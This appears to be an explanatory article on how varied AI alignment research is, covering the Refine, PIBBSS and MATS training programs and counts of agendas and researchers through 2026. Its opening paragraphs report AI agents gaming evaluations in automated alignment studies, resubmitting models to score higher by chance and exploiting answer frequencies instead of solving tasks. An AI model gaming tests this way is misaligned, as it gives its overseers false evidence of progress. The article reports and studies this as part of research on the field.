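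Even here, the client had to know what to measure. The team found that improvements on a single benchmark didn't generalize, so a client who picked only one could have accepted a useless method. The monitors also detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to score higher by chance. In the April study, agents found that the most common answer to a math problem was often correct, and used this to score well without solving the intended task. The researchers noticed because they understood the task well enough to recognize a shortcut.

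One of the August experiments came closer to what Wentworth had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version, which needed only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an alignment test using Petri, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the test covered the same ten failures, so a client relying on the score would learn little about failures nobody had thought to test for. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

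In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) make a more general version of Wentworth's objection. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Somebody has to judge whether tests on today's models reveal anything about a more capable one, and how much many imperfect studies prove together. People are bad at both, and training agents to win human approval leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. The agents also share training data and often the same underlying model, so their mistakes may be more alike than human researchers' mistakes, and agreement between studies that rest on the same error is very weak evidence.

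## Refine and PIBBSS, programs built to produce new approaches

Refine tried to produce new approaches mostly by teaching newcomers differently. PIBBSS instead recruited people from other disciplines and kept the usual specialist mentors.

### Three months with a generalist

Refine ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then at Conjecture's offices in London, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Its five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

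Shimi wanted participants to form their own view of the problem before a specialist gave them one, and this shaped most of the program:

- Before the start, participants read posts that took different views of alignment, so that they would not learn one account first and judge the others by it.
- They spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on the epistemology of alignment, which asks how anyone can learn about a problem that mostly hasn't happened yet. Shimi hoped this would point them toward the central questions and leave them plenty of room in how to answer.
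- For the next ten weeks they worked on their own ideas, whereas a MATS scholar usually began with a mentor's. They discussed each idea's assumptions, strengths and failings with Shimi. If they saw a clear way to improve it, they kept going. If not, they wrote it up and tried something else.
- The only mentor was Shimi, a generalist with no agenda for them to join.

Five specialists (Hubinger, Wentworth, Kosoy, Steve Byrnes and Ramana Kumar) each agreed to assess the work of at least a few participants at the end of the program. This timing delayed the specialists' influence but probably didn't remove it, because participants who hoped for a grant or a job afterwards had some reason to write things that established researchers would like.

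### Zero out of five

Shimi had set a demanding target. He wanted more conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and he named Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes as models. In November 2022 he published the results on Conjecture's website:

- Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, which were not radically different from established approaches.
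- One was still developing a research bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, meaning work that helps the field grow.
- One felt a need to learn more before working directly on alignment.

By his own target, Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5. He was still happy with much of what had happened. Participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than whatever they would have done instead. Several alignment researchers told him that participants understood the problem deeply by the end. (He added that some participants had worked in alignment before Refine, and that other researchers' feedback was negative.)

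The posts give some idea of how new the ideas were. Ruby's *Refine* (2022), the forum's index of them, includes Bricman's proposal for tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, which is close to the subject of ELK. Shen asked what would happen if people approached AI safety as an engineering safety problem, and also wrote *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* and *I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time*.

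### Shimi's explanations

Shimi blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on the websites, Slacks and Discords of effective altruists and rationalists (the online community around Yudkowsky's essays), which attracted people who were alike in many ways. He wrote that he was never going to end up with a linguist or a sociologist. The participants came from different countries, but they had found the program through the same few communities. This fits Wentworth's view that newcomers are similar before anyone trains them.

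He also thought he should have selected harder for four traits: wanting to start on conceptual alignment right away, coping with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating ideas, and making mistakes and learning from them. Most participants did well on these overall, but each had at least one to work on.

His third explanation was the program itself. Most of the discussion had covered two of his own themes, unbounded optimization and what he called "epistemological vigilance", and feedback on participants' ideas. He now thought participants should begin with explicit exercises, finding flaws in models of alignment, and "a sweeping tour of the state of the art". Without that background, a mentor had to spend much of the time turning participants' ideas into something relevant to alignment.

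This was a considerable concession, because Shimi had complained in July that people overestimated how much of the literature a newcomer needed. A tour covers much less than the whole literature, but AGISF tried to provide the same kind of shared foundation, and Wentworth's trainees had spent part of that summer looking for holes in plans. Shimi's remedies also conflict to some extent. A linguist would probably bring more unusual ideas than another reader of the Alignment Forum, but would need a longer tour before those ideas were useful.

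Shimi had also come to doubt that creating new researchers was the right goal. He argued that it leaves the next generation to find out what would solve alignment. That might be sensible if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas himself, but he had a plan for studying the question with his epistemology team at Conjecture. He also thought he was worse at field-building than almost every field-builder he knew. For these reasons, he planned no further cohorts.

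Part of his original motive had also disappeared. When he first thought of Refine, most other programs did not exist or were not well established, and people outside America had nowhere to go in person. By November he thought MATS was doing a great job of training conceptual researchers, and its organizers seemed willing to borrow some of Refine's ideas. The main thing he did not expect MATS to provide was recruits with very different backgrounds, though he thought PIBBSS might.

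### How much five people can show

One cohort of five can rule out only very high success rates. If each Refine participant had an independent 10% chance of developing a radically different agenda, the chance that all five would fail would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With a 20% chance each, it would be 33%, and with a 50% chance, only 3%. It would take 29 failures in a row, or about six cohorts, to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 10%.

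A rate of 10% would also have been impressive, since the field had few people like those on Shimi's list. Shimi had no other program to compare with, and when someone asked whether MATS had similar statistics, he didn't know of any.

Refine's result is evidence against the hope that most people will develop a new agenda if they aren't given an existing one. It is weaker evidence on whether specialist mentors suppress variety, because all five participants still had the same mentor, and that mentor had strong views.

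Shimi also judged the participants within weeks of the program's end. Leake later founded an alignment organization that works on agent foundations, and introduced it in *Orthogonal*. Leake wrote that the organization largely shared MIRI's model of AI risk. Its plan could still be original, but Shimi might reasonably have counted it as another established approach. Gietelink Oldenziel joined the PIBBSS board in 2024.

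### Recruiting from other disciplines

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, pairs researchers from other fields with mentors in alignment. Its organizers believed that people who study brains, evolution or economies already understand things about intelligent behavior that could help with AI. They also wanted fellows to notice problems that alignment researchers were neglecting.

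In 2022 PIBBSS chose 20 fellows from 121 applicants and gave them 14 mentors. Roughly five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. This mix was about as diverse as 5.6 equally represented disciplines. Only four fellows had prior technical exposure to AI risk, so the cohort took part in a six-week reading group before the 12-week fellowship began.

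A mentor's assumptions probably have less influence on someone with graduate training in another subject, who already has a way of thinking to compare them with. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, six said the program had been a better use of their time than the alternative, and two said it had been equally good. Some valued the new perspectives fellows gave them on their own research, so in those pairs ideas also passed from fellow to mentor.

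The organizers estimated that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that the program had significantly affected what 12 of them went on to do. The wide range in the first estimate suggests that the organizers found progress hard to define.

The organizers also thought that too little of the progress had reached other people. Fellows with academic careers sometimes aimed for something like a journal article when a forum post would have been faster. When a reader asked why the organizers had not linked to the research they praised, they replied that much of it was still unpublished. Ideas shared only with a mentor may help that mentor, but they do little to make the field more varied.

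### Where outside knowledge was hard to use

About 11 of the fellows worked on agent foundations, complex systems, or digital minds and brain-inspired AI. Their projects made valuable progress most consistently, and about half of them built research momentum. The organizers thought this was because the fellows' home disciplines shared similar questions and language with these research areas. For example, a philosopher who studies decision theory can talk to an agent foundations researcher almost immediately.

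Fellows who worked on the foundations of prosaic alignment had more trouble. Applying evolutionary theory to the training of a neural network, for example, requires working out what in the network corresponds to a gene, an organism or an environment, and nobody had a good enough account of this. Most of the successful projects were by fellows who already knew some machine learning. The organizers decided to teach more machine learning and to prefer applicants with some experience in it for prosaic projects.

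PIBBSS had therefore reached much the same conclusion as Shimi, that outsiders were most useful to the largest part of the field once they had learned some of what insiders knew. Learning it needn't make their ideas the same, but it limits how far a program can avoid a common curriculum.

In 2022 the organizers attracted too few people from political theory, law, institutional economics and sociology, which they called a missed opportunity. Shimi cited the shortage as evidence that every training program he knew had trouble reaching people far from alignment.

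The second cohort, in 2023, had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. *Retrospective*, by Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, reported that these fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than the first cohort. Most still studied natural systems. One exception was Gabriel Weil, a law professor, who proposed using strict liability and punitive damages to make AI companies pay for risks too large to insure. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behavior of army ants, looked at whether groups of language models might develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks.

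A few fellows had no mentor. Ammann and Nešić allowed this only when they were excited about the person's idea and had evidence that the person could work alone, and they thought the arrangement had gone well. These fellows had more independence than Refine's participants. They were also carefully chosen from a cohort of mostly late-stage PhD students and postdocs, so their success is weak evidence of how an undergraduate would do.

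### Why a MATS leader gave money to PIBBSS

In 2024 Ryan Kidd, a leader of MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000. He explained in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that the program mainly supported basic research that was unlikely to succeed but might become critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected, as in Soares's sharp left turn. He thought MATS had the better portfolio on its own. But MATS and the AI companies already supported a lot of other work, so he thought it made sense for PIBBSS to fund what they neglected.

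Kidd also wanted more of what MATS calls "Connectors", people who link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He thought MATS was far from ideal for training them, because it selected scholars to suit established mentors' preferences rather than for their original ideas. Shimi had said much the same in 2022, but the criticism is more convincing from Kidd, who ran MATS and wanted it to succeed.

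He thought a program for Connectors should last 12 to 24 months, compared with ten weeks for the main part of MATS. If he was right, Refine's three months were far too short for its target, and so is a PIBBSS fellowship. PIBBSS had begun to address this in January 2024, when it took on several full-time research affiliates.

As evidence that PIBBSS could find new approaches, Kidd cited Weil's work on liability, Martín Soto's work on decision theory, and Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics to understand neural networks. Computational mechanics is a theory from physics about what a system must keep track of to predict its future. Shai's work is a good example of an idea from another field becoming a line of alignment research, though Ammann noted that the work was already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to help.

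Kidd hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows. He worried that the program was moving toward mainstream interpretability, and he wanted it to remain a home for "weird ideas".

### The move toward today's models

By the time Ammann answered Kidd, she had handed the directorship to Nešić and Lucas Teixeira and taken a job at ARIA, a British government research agency, as *New Executive Team & Board* announced. She agreed that PIBBSS had changed and defended the change. After two years she had not been entirely happy with its research. She had seen many appealing theories come to nothing because their authors had no feedback to guide them. She still wanted projects to start from theory, but she also wanted them to make predictions that someone could test on a real system.

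Wanting feedback is a respectable reason for researchers to converge, and it doesn't depend on mentors or a syllabus. It leads them to look for something they can experiment on, and today's language models are by far the easiest option, so researchers from very different fields can end up studying the same few systems.

Ammann wanted experimental machine learning to make up about 10 to 15% of a cohort and said she would start to worry above 20%. The 2024 PIBBSS cohort probably exceeded 20%, since at least three of its 12 projects involved experiments on language models. The organizers also noted more work on present-day systems than in 2023. Six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at least 7 out of 10, but the organizers still planned to balance research directions better in 2025.

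Those three projects also show why counting only research topics can mislead. Aron Vallinder took ideas about how cooperation evolves in human cultures and tested them on language models. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied the features that a popular interpretability method identifies inside a network. He found that they tend to appear together in patterns, although many researchers had treated them as independent. Baram Sosis tried to measure what models believe while they reason. At least the first two brought ideas or experience from other fields to a subject that many others were studying.

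### PIBBSS in 2025 and 2026

PIBBSS added a track on cooperation among AI systems to its 2025 fellowship. It had also begun to look for promising research directions itself, and chose renormalization as one of them. Renormalization is a set of techniques physicists use to work out which small details of a system still matter at larger scales. In *Opportunity Space*, Greenspan (2025) proposed treating neural networks as complex statistical systems and applying these techniques to them. PIBBSS then advertised in *Call for Collaboration* for affiliates who would work on set research programs and meet the program leaders every week.

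That is close to the accelerated PhD Shimi had described, with a newer agenda. It may also be a natural result of success, because once a program finds an approach that seems promising, it needs people to develop it, and those people have less time to look for others. Renormalization adds to the methods available in interpretability, but like most of that subfield, it is a bet on understanding neural networks, so it shares an assumption with the rest of prosaic alignment.

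By early 2026 PIBBSS had renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, though the fellowship kept the old name. PrincInt was advertising two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute, a mathematics center in Toronto. All of them were on mathematical foundations for interpretability, with renormalization as one of the topics.

The fellowship itself stayed broader. After a summer 2026 cohort in London, PIBBSS planned its first winter cohort, for about 20 researchers in Cape Town from November. It invited applications from political theory, media studies, the humanities and linguistics, which is one of the two fields Shimi said Refine could never have reached. According to the announcement, the fellowship has more than 73 alumni, some of whom now work at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and elsewhere. The announcement doesn't include how many still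 work on alignment, or how many had ideas that became agendas other people took up.

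## How MATS answered and what its trainees did, 2023 to 2024

Refine ended after one cohort and PIBBSS stayed small, but MATS grew from 31 scholars in summer 2022 to 60 in summer 2023. Its leaders wanted to move quickly because they expected AGI fairly soon, and since 2022 MATS had been trying to get as many people working on safety in parallel as was prudent. Critics thought programs like this were growing the field too fast and filling it with people who were naive or deferred too much.

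### "Download but don't defer"

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, accepted that these were real problems. Against deference, he listed several measures:

- A month into the in-person phase, each scholar had to submit a research plan. It named a threat model (an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe), explained how the project would help, and set out what the scholar would do by when.
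- The seminars included speakers with opposing views of alignment.
- Scholars usually shared an office with others who had the same mentor, so MATS tried to mix the groups in housing and in the discussion groups for Alignment 201, Ngo's follow-up course.
- Scholars could change mentors, and several did when their interests diverged.
- MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without taking it on trust.

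Kidd also thought it helped that scholars spent far more time with one another than with their mentors. A reader objected that this could be part of the problem, because novices who don't learn from experienced people learn their research habits from other novices. In the reader's view, too little deference was one cause of the naivety that critics complained about, and a worse danger than too much. The reader wanted more mentors who were willing to teach. MATS largely agreed, and had generally turned away scholars without a mentor because it believed mentors' accumulated knowledge was extremely useful for producing strong, original researchers.

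The reader is clearly right about skills such as running an experiment or spotting a flawed proof, but less clearly so about the nature of the alignment problem, which experienced people disagree about.

Nearly all of Kidd's measures reduce a mentor's influence over a scholar but don't affect who the mentors are. If all the mentors share an assumption, a scholar can question their own mentor, live with another mentor's scholars and still never meet anyone who rejects that assumption. Kidd did mention a "diverse portfolio of alignment agendas", which depends on the choice of mentors, but he didn't explain how MATS kept it diverse.

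Kidd didn't promise more varied applicants either. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety and effective altruist websites, and it required about as much background as AGISF provided. This was partly deliberate, because he wanted people who cared about reducing the risk from AI, and he feared that others would use the training to make AI more capable. But Shimi had blamed much the same channels for Refine's applicants being so similar.

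### What happened to the measures in practice

It was hard to limit mentors' influence on the summer 2023 cohort. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports that about a quarter of scholars attended none of the four Alignment 201 discussions, and only about 15% attended all of them. Some mentors had told their scholars to give the course low priority, and some also told them to put their research ahead of the research plan. The average plan scored 74 out of 100. Scholars tended to lose the most points on the threat model and on how the project would help, the parts that required them to examine their assumptions. Few people went to the 23 seminars, so MATS decided to hold fewer.

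For the next cohort, MATS replaced the course with seven weekly discussions of AI strategy. More than half of the scholars wanted fewer, and MATS made the discussions voluntary from then on. Scholars had only about two months to finish a project, and anything that broadened their view took time away from it.

In summer 2023, about a quarter of MATS scholars reported "total creative control" over their research direction, another quarter picked from a list or received an assigned project, and the rest were somewhere in between. Shimi's description of MATS as an accelerated PhD still fitted reasonably well. In a post collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd used nearly the same phrase as a selling point.

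One scholar told Rocket and colleagues that MATS had made them more realistic about judging agendas, after they had perhaps been thinking of "too grand agendas off the bat." This could be seen as a newcomer developing judgment or giving up on the kind of idea Shimi wanted.

### Too many projects with visible results?

In summer 2023, MATS had 15 mentors, ten of them returning from the previous round, who between them represented about a dozen agendas. About a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, which test whether an AI has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or stage an example of one. About a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. (A project could fall under more than one category, so these shares can't give an effective number of agendas.)

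A commenter on the retrospective thought this partly confirmed a worry that MATS was favoring projects with quick, easily seen results over more speculative and neglected ones. When asked what the shares should have been, the commenter suggested perhaps half as much or less.

MATS replied that the program was mainly for prosaic alignment, and that projects which often "touch reality" tend to reduce the risk most. It supported more speculative work partly as a hedge and partly in case the field needed a new paradigm. That summer's cohort included work on agent foundations and on cooperation among several AIs.

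MATS also admitted that its choice of mentors depended somewhat on its funders' preferences, and it was looking for other funders so it could make more speculative bets. It had turned down only about two people who wanted to be mentors, so it wasn't rejecting many unusual agendas, although researchers with such agendas may not have offered to mentor.

### The interpretability winter

In winter 2023–24, MATS admitted 63 scholars from 429 applicants. MATS reported that 52% of the final talks featured interpretability, and that these talks filled the first day of a two-day symposium. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37% of the talks. Neel Nanda, who worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, mentored ten of the 63 scholars.

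MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, so a single cohort equaled about an eighth of the field. It was concerned that choosing too many mentors of one kind could "unintentionally steer" what the field worked on. It concluded that mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented and planned to reduce its share.

Akash, who had helped write the list of traps for newcomers, complained in the comments that the mentor pool gave too much weight to interpretability. He began with a survey that asked 23 scholars which organizations they most wanted to see at a career fair. Their top three choices were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS answered that those companies had the leading teams on the agendas most scholars were working on. Akash thought the influence ran both ways, and that MATS shaped scholars' interests by selecting both them and their mentors.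 He wanted many more AI governance mentors, but acknowledged that his work on AI policy might bias him.

Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a DeepMind employee, thought the preferences were reasonable because interpretability researchers had good teams to join at those companies and some alignment research requires direct access to the most advanced models. He also said that scholars often, though not always, want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS. This is one mentor's impression, but he had taught more scholars than most. If he is right, the mix of mentors in one winter affects the field for years.

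MATS said it had few governance mentors because few were available. In summer 2023 it approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and one was interested. For its 2024 programs it approached 25 and heard back from seven, and it had four governance mentors for summer 2024.

Whether interpretability crowded out other work depends on whether money or mentors were scarce. Money was short in winter 2023–24, and MATS couldn't admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted. Places given to interpretability mentors might therefore have gone to others, which supports the complaint about that cohort. Crowding out doesn't explain the lack of governance research, since there were few mentors for it. Even if Akash had got everything he asked for, the field would have had more policy research but no more conceptual alignment research.

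### Choosing mentors by committee

By winter 2024–25, MATS had many more mentors to choose from. It received 87 applications from prospective mentors who wanted 223 scholars in total, but it expected to have 80. Its choice of mentors, which Kidd had barely discussed in 2023, now had a large effect on what scholars would study.

MATS called its selection process a "chain of trust". MATS selected advisors, the advisors helped select mentors, the mentors selected scholars, and the scholars often chose the specific projects. MATS listed about 100 potential advisors, invited about 30 and got 12. The advisors worked at AI companies, nonprofits, policy institutes and grantmakers, and most had more than one specialty. Six worked on interpretability, six on control or on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and only one on agent foundations.

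Advisors rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in areas the advisors knew, and the median applicant had four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more. It also accepted some applicants with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors shared some biases.

That exception matters because averaging ratings disadvantages proposals that divide experts. An applicant whom four advisors all rate at 7 gets in. One who gets two 9s and two 4s averages 6.5 and has to rely on the exception, even though two of the advisors may think the proposal is the best they have read. MATS also paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas, but it had only one specialist in agent foundations, so it had to rely on that person's judgment there.

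One commenter wanted MATS to name its advisors, arguing that statistics about their backgrounds gave outsiders too little information to check the chain of trust. MATS replied that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, as in academic peer review. It later named 10 of the 12, including Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS scholar. The advisors it added for summer 2025 included Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been in Refine.

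The next table compares mentor applicants, the mentors MATS accepted, and the scholars assigned to those mentors. "Oversight and control" covers ways to supervise an AI on tasks people can't easily check and to prevent it from doing harm even if it is misaligned. "Agency" covers agent foundations, cooperation among AIs and some other work on how agents form and pursue goals.

| Research area | Would-be mentors | Accepted mentors | Scholars |
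|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Effective number of areas | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 |

MATS accepted 61% of the mentor applicants in oversight and control but 29% of those in interpretability. The effective number of research areas fell slightly at each step, from applicants to mentors to scholars, but stayed close to the maximum of five. The second drop was larger because governance and agency mentors had fewer scholars each. This supports Nanda's advice, under the winter 2023–24 retrospective, to count scholars instead of mentors.

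MATS kept its promise about interpretability. The figures for earlier cohorts list only three areas by name, so the table below groups all others as a fourth, and the effective number of areas cannot exceed four.

| Cohort | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | Everything else | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 3.3 |
| Summer 2024 (planned) | 35% | 17% | 27% | 21% | 3.7 |
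| Winter 2024–25 | 23% | 22% | 31% | 23% | 3.9 |

So MATS became more varied by this measure within a year, even though interpretability was still the most popular area among would-be mentors. It could do this because far more people offered to mentor than it had places for, and a smaller program might not have had that choice.

Most of the places that interpretability lost went to oversight and control, which is also largely prosaic, meaning that it assumes future AI will resemble today's. If interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control are counted as one area on that basis, the effective number for winter 2024–25 falls to about 1.6. Ten of the 77 scholars worked on agency, the area that includes most of the conceptual research.

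### What the trainees started

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed participants from its first four rounds, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a forum post. People who had left the field were probably less likely to reply, so the true share still working in it may be lower.

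The published results don't compare which agendas alumni favored before and after the program, so we can't use them to determine whether it made alumni more alike. Many alumni who planned to stay in research mentioned an interest in mechanistic interpretability. One respondent thought the most valuable part had been "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers." This person had learned how those researchers think, but the survey doesn't show whether they also deferred to the researchers' views. Of the respondents, 82% said their peers had provided much or most of the value of MATS, compared with 72% for mentors, so any effect the program had on scholars' ideas didn't come only through mentors.

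Some trainees did start organizations of their own. The best-known is Apollo Research, run by Hobbhahn, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Hobbhahn had been a scholar under Hubinger in winter 2022–23 and had worked on interpretability. One survey respondent wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Hobbhahn explained that founders need to know and trust one another, and that the program let them see each other's research without committing to anything. Putting newcomers together helped create a new organization in this case, but its subject was less unusual, since evaluations were already the largest category of MATS projects in summer 2023.

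Activation steering is a better example of a new method. A researcher finds a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with some behavior, then adds or subtracts that pattern while the model runs to change what it does. In the winter 2023–24 retrospective, one mentor credited the whole line of research to work with scholars a year earlier. Rocket and colleagues also wrote that MATS had helped pioneer it. Because the scholars developed it with a mentor, it shows that apprenticeship can lead to something new when the mentor is also exploring, but not that trainees will leave their mentors' agendas.

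Another alumnus organized two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment, and thought they probably wouldn't have happened in any form without MATS. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how models such as neural networks learn. It is the basis of developmental interpretability, which studies how structures form inside a network during training. Two leading researchers in developmental interpretability, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, joined MATS as mentors in winter 2023–24, so later scholars could choose to work on it. This evidence shows that a trainee helped the agenda spread, but it doesn't show that MATS produced it.

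In 2023, Kidd also counted Leap Labs and a team at MIRI led by Vivek Hebbar among the alumni's new ventures. Scholars in the spring 2024 extension, a further period of funded research, founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Hebbar's team worked on what MATS called empirical agent foundations, and was the most theoretical of these ventures. By mid-2024, MIRI had moved toward governance and the team's research there had stopped. Kidd regretted the end of the project. Peter Barnett, a member of the team, was by then working on technical governance.

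### Alice, Bob and the pull of visible progress

In December 2024, Wentworth published a post-mortem of the alignment field. He thought most researchers had ended up working on problems that were easy to make progress on, and he used a story about two newcomers to illustrate how this happens.

Alice works on ELK for a few months, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and switches to something else. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets modest but visible results, feels that he is making progress, and stays. Wentworth thought Bob's results did very little to help prevent a catastrophe, but funders can see those results and have no good way to measure how much they help.

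A field can narrow even if its training is neutral, as in this story, where nobody taught Alice or Bob to prefer one agenda. Suppose a program sends 50 newcomers a year to hard problems like ELK and 50 to problems with quick results. Each year, 40% of the people on hard problems carry on, compared with 80% of the others. The field eventually settles at about 83 people on hard problems and 250 on the rest. The effective number of kinds of problem is then 1.6, compared with 2 in an evenly divided field. To keep the field evenly divided, the program would have to send three newcomers to hard problems for every one it sent to the others.

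Kidd's measures against deference wouldn't help with this, because Alice didn't defer to anyone. A better choice of mentors would help only if she could also find a grant or a job after the program, when she still had little work to show.

MATS's reports contain some evidence of this pressure. At the end of the summer 2023 program, 75% of scholars considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. The following winter, over 60% still did. Scholars who wanted to continue into the extension needed approval from MATS, which took outside funding into account. Of the winter scholars, 42 applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for that funding, and 30 received it. They had to make their case within about ten weeks of starting, which would be much harder for Alice than for Bob.

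MATS also suggested that winter scholars worried less about their publication record because they had focused on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly". In 2022, Wentworth had treated changing projects often as a sign of progress, and some mentors in summer 2023 still told scholars to pivot often and not to worry about output. By then, pivoting often was already in tension with producing publishable work, and a scholar who needed a grant had good reason to choose the publishable project.

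The end of Hebbar's team looks a little like Alice's story, since a theoretical project stopped and at least one researcher went into governance. But MIRI was changing its whole strategy at the time, so the project's end may have had nothing to do with a lack of visible results.

### Is Bob making a mistake?

Wentworth's story shows why people gather on problems with visible progress. Whether that is bad depends on whether those problems matter, and he mostly assumed they don't. If debate turns out to be a good way to supervise a very capable AI, Bob was right to stay. MATS's 2023 argument for projects that test ideas against reality applies here too. In a field without an accepted theory, a result that can surprise you is one of the few ways to discover you are wrong. Ammann had reached a similar conclusion at PIBBSS.

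Alice's departure may also be a sign of a healthy field. If she understands the problem well and can't make progress on it, somebody else might do better, and she might do better elsewhere. But it's bad for the field if everyone who tries the problem leaves after a few months for the same reason. Some problems may take five years to produce results, and the field will never find out which ones if it judges people every few months.

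The selection argument is therefore strongest for someone who already believes, as Soares did, that most popular work avoids the central difficulty. Others can accept that selection works as described and still be content with the results. The MATS figures don't settle this disagreement, because although the program became more evenly spread across research areas in 2024, most of those areas offer Bob's kind of progress.

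Wentworth had also changed his mind about training. In 2022 he thought it could save people years. By the end of 2024 he thought it couldn't replace years of technical study, and he wanted the field to recruit people with about as much technical knowledge as a physics postdoc. Few MATS scholars had that much. In winter 2023–24, 28% had a PhD or were studying for one. Wentworth had been a mentor the previous summer but wasn't on that winter's list of mentors.

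His new view suggests that newcomers also end up alike because they lack the tools for harder problems and so choose easier ones. If so, neither providing more varied mentors nor telling scholars to think for themselves would help much on its own. But recruiting mostly physicists would give the field a different shared toolkit, with different blind spots.

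## How varied alignment research is in 2025 and 2026

The list of alignment agendas is much longer than in 2022, but researchers are spread very unevenly across it. The fullest list is in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series. The team collected more than 3,000 links, used language models to pre-sort them, reviewed the results by hand, and placed about 800 under roughly 70 agendas. They spent only about two hours on each agenda, but they asked 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their own work.

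The team treated work as one agenda if it shared methods, aims or collaborators. It did not require an agenda to have an account of the alignment problem and a plan for solving it, so the list includes both tightly organized projects and "iterative alignment", the everyday work of training models to behave better, which the team called "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious".

### Many agendas, few people on some of them

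Arb Research estimated the full-time staff on most agendas. It gave a single estimate for all branches of iterative alignment, which leaves 64 entries to compare. Most estimates are ranges, such as 10 to 50, so the table uses the middle of each range, or the minimum where Arb gave only that.

| Kind of work | Agendas | People (rough) | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and monitoring models' behavior | 17 | 1,110 | 44% |
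| Interpretability | 14 | 660 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including attacks on models | 12 | 530 | 21% |
| Building systems that are safe by design | 3 | 60 | 3% |
| Aligning groups of AIs, or AI with society | 6 | 50 | 2% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 4 | 50 | 2% |
| Theory | 8 | 40 | 2% |

The counts for each agenda add up to about 2,500. This overstates the number of people because one person can appear under several agendas, so the shares are more useful than the totals.

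The effective number of agendas across the 64 entries is about 17. Without iterative alignment, which the team put at more than 500 people "in some sense", it rises to about 34. The figure therefore depends heavily on whether someone who fine-tunes a commercial chatbot counts as an alignment researcher. If the entries are grouped into the seven kinds of work, the effective number is only about 3.2.

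Eighteen of the 64 agendas (28%) have at most ten people each, and together they have about 4% of the people. In 2022 Gleave saw a few large agendas and a long tail of agendas with one to three people each. The field still has roughly that shape, with more people in both the large and small agendas.

Theory is where counting agendas and counting people differ most. It has one in eight of the agendas and fewer than one in fifty of the people. Even if every theoretical agenda were at the top of its range, theory would have less than 3%. (Agent foundations in general has no estimate, but the team named only eight people, which would hardly change the result.)

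Several agendas from 2022 are still active. Natural abstractions and ARC's theoretical work on explaining neural networks each have between one and ten people working on them. Three people work on the agenda that includes infra-Bayesianism. Experiments on extracting a model's hidden knowledge, which grew partly out of ELK, have 20 to 40.

The list probably undercounts theory. The team admitted that the list mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write papers about. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, also pointed out that the company's entry had three invented titles attached to links to real papers. The team has since corrected them, but nobody knows how many similar errors remain.

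### Papers and organizations

Two quite different counts also show very little theory. The first used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 through mid-2026. It labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety papers and sorted those into 17 topics. The second, from 2025, counted staff at organizations that focus on AI safety and assigned each organization to a single area.

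| What is counted | Areas | Effective number | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on agendas, 2025 | 64 | 17 | 1.7% |
| Conference papers, 2019–2026 | 17 | 6.1 | 1.2% |
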